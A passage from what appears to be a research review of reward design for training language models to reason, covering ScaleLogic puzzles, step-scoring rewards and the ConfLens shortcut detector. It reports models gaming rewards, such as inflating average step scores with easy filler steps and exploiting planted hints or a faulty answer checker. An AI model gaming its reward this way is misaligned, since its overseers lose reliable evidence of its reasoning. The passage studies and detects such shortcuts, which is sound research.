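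### Logic puzzles with a proof for each option

ScaleLogic, a puzzle generator from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?*, aims to remove shortcuts from the questions themselves. Each puzzle has a list of facts and rules and, usually, four candidate conclusions. The solver must find the conclusion that follows from the list. The program builds a puzzle in three steps:

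1. It constructs a separate proof for each candidate, working backwards from the conclusion to the facts it needs.
2. It leaves one proof intact and breaks each of the others, either by deleting a fact or rule or by adding or removing a "not".
3. It adds a few irrelevant rules, uses random five-letter words for the properties, and shuffles the facts and candidates.

A typical rule is "If Alice is abcde, Alice is bcdef", so general knowledge doesn't help. The broken proofs are nearly complete, so the solver has to search carefully to tell them from the intact one. Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 puzzles of each kind with a theorem prover, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from given facts, and found no errors in the answer keys.

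The paper includes no version of the task with several correct conclusions, and the prompt states that exactly one candidate can be derived. The model can therefore stop after finding a complete proof of one candidate, or rule out three and choose the fourth.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on logic puzzles with a reward of 1 for the right conclusion and 0 otherwise. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the proof's depth. Doubling the depth doubled the training needed for puzzles with only "if–then" rules, but multiplied it by six for the richest puzzles, which also used "and", "or", "not" and rules about everyone. Training on the deepest of the richest puzzles raised the model's average score on eight mathematics and science tests from 49.4% to 60.1%, while training on the simplest puzzles raised it to at most 52.0%.

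A further comparison used the richest logic at a moderate depth and gave each method a similar amount of training.

| Training | ScaleLogic puzzles | Average of eight other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Reward for the right answer | 90.3% | 55.7% |
| Reward for the right format only | 37.4% | 49.4% |
| Random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |

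Only the reward for right answers improved performance on other tests. Supervised fine-tuning produced the best scores on the puzzles but by far the worst on the other tests, so accuracy on the training task can be a poor guide to general reasoning ability.

Another experiment varied the number of candidates, and therefore the chance of a lucky guess. The average score on the other tests was 52.5% after training with two candidates, 55.7% with four and about 56.3% with six. Longer training could explain part of this increase, because each model trained until it reached 90% on its own puzzles. Estimated from the fitted curve, this took about 37, 98 and 174 steps respectively.

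Wang and colleagues also sampled 2,000 responses from a trained model and examined the reasoning in the 1,768 that had the right answer. A program extracted about 50 statements from each and checked them with a theorem prover, and 94.6% of the statements followed from the facts. In 89.4% of the responses, the earlier statements were enough to establish the final answer. The true figure may be higher, because the program could miss valid arguments that worked by elimination or skipped steps.

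An all-or-nothing reward on the answer can therefore produce mostly sound reasoning without any check on the steps. But the responses averaged 2.7 statements that did not follow, so many responses might fail a judge who requires every step to be correct. The audit did not include the untrained model, so it can't show how much training improved the reasoning.

### Rewards that check the steps

A more direct way to encourage sound reasoning is to reward it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried this with a very small model of 100 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems for which a program knows every correct step. During reinforcement learning, one type of reward combined the answer with the steps:

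reward = α × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (share of steps that are correct)

A stricter rule rewarded a right answer only if every step was correct, which extends all-or-nothing scoring from the answer to the whole solution.

The model was trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations and tested on problems with 15 to 20. Basing the reward on the steps as well as the answer raised its success rate on a single attempt by 4–5% compared with rewarding the answer alone. A solution counted as a success only if its answer and all its steps were correct, so the gain was in solutions with correct reasoning. Both the strict rule, which gave no partial credit for steps, and a mixture with α = 0.2, which did, worked well.

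Most questions don't come with a complete list of correct steps. For medical questions, Fan and colleagues used Med-PRM, a model trained to score reasoning steps from 0 to 1. Their method, PROSE, uses the lowest step score as the reward, or 0 if it can't find a final answer. Without an answer key, PROSE raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on four medical tests from 63.5% to 74.0%, compared with 67.1% for training on the majority answer.

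Rewarding the average step score instead of the lowest one failed. On one test, the reward rose almost to its maximum while accuracy fell to 0.9 points below the untrained model's. When the lowest score was the reward, accuracy rose by 8.5 points. A policy can raise its average by surrounding a bad step with easy ones, but it can raise the lowest score only by improving or removing its worst step.

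This is a reason for caution about partial credit for reasoning, where the policy can add any number of steps. Partial credit for a multi-answer question is less easily exploited in this way, because the number of options is fixed. The PROSE result also isn't evidence for 0-or-1 rewards in general, since the lowest step score is still a graded reward. When Fan and colleagues instead used Med-PRM to pick one answer and rewarded only responses that matched it, accuracy on the same test was 70.9%, against 72.4% for PROSE.

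### Early commitment to an answer

A response can contain plausible steps that had little to do with how the model chose its answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, look for this by tracking when the model settles on an answer. Their method, ConfLens, cuts the reasoning off after each step and measures how concentrated the model's probabilities for the final answer are. If the model is nearly certain after the first few steps, the later steps may only justify an answer it had already chosen.

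They tested ConfLens on three kinds of shortcut:

- a prompt that says a Stanford professor believes in a particular answer
- training questions with the answer hidden in the question number
- a faulty checker that also accepts any number divisible by 5

These are the mathematics versions, and the tests on computer code used similar shortcuts. A response counted as a shortcut if its answer passed the check only because of the hint or fault. Confidence tended to be high early in these responses, while it grew more gradually in the others.

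Given one shortcut response and one faithful response by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to mathematics problems, ConfLens would rank them correctly 78% of the time for the professor's hint, 87% for the hidden answer and over 90% for the faulty checker. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The figures for code, in the same order, were 64%, 77% and 77%. ConfLens also detected shortcuts better than GPT-4o, which read the reasoning.

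For multi-answer questions, an experimenter would need to track confidence in each option separately, because a policy might recognise at once that 23 is prime but need to work out whether 29 is. Early confidence can also mean that a question is easy, and a policy that reasons badly for a while before guessing would not commit early. ConfLens could help pick out responses for closer inspection, but it can't replace a judgement of whether the reasoning is correct.

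### What a direct test would need

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same multi-answer questions and change only the reward. The main comparison would be all-or-nothing credit against proportional subset credit, with per-option credit as a third condition. Each copy should have the same group size, number of sampled responses and number of updates. The experimenter should also record total response length, because a reward that leads to longer reasoning uses more computation.

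ScaleLogic could supply some of the test questions. Its generator could vary how many proofs it leaves intact, and the prompt could omit the statement that only one conclusion follows. The solver would then have to consider every candidate, and a theorem prover could check much of the reasoning. The test would also need ordinary exam questions, because ScaleLogic's random words remove the wording cues that a policy might exploit.

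Comparing rewards requires several runs of each. In Schumann and Riezler's experiments, the standard deviation of process accuracy between runs ranged from 0.6 to 4.2 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two rewards with three runs each would have a standard error of 1.6 points, so the experiment could easily miss a real gain of 2 points. Ten runs each would reduce the standard error to 0.9. Judging more responses also reduces error. When process accuracy is near 50%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 3.5 points with 200 responses, compared with 1.1 with 2,000.

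Besides exact-match accuracy, the experimenter should record three things:

- **Process accuracy.** The judge should not know which reward produced a response. A more accurate model will give right answers to harder questions, where faulty reasoning is more common, so the comparison should include a separate figure for questions that both models answer correctly.
- **Options-only accuracy.** If the model gets better during training at choosing the exact set without seeing the question, it has probably learned to use cues in the options.
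- **Transfer to open-ended questions.** After training on questions like the prime-number one, the model could be asked to list all the primes between 20 and 35. It would have to find 23, 29 and 31 without any options to eliminate. The transfer tests of EARS, by contrast, used other multi-answer questions, so they could not separate better reasoning from greater skill with the format.
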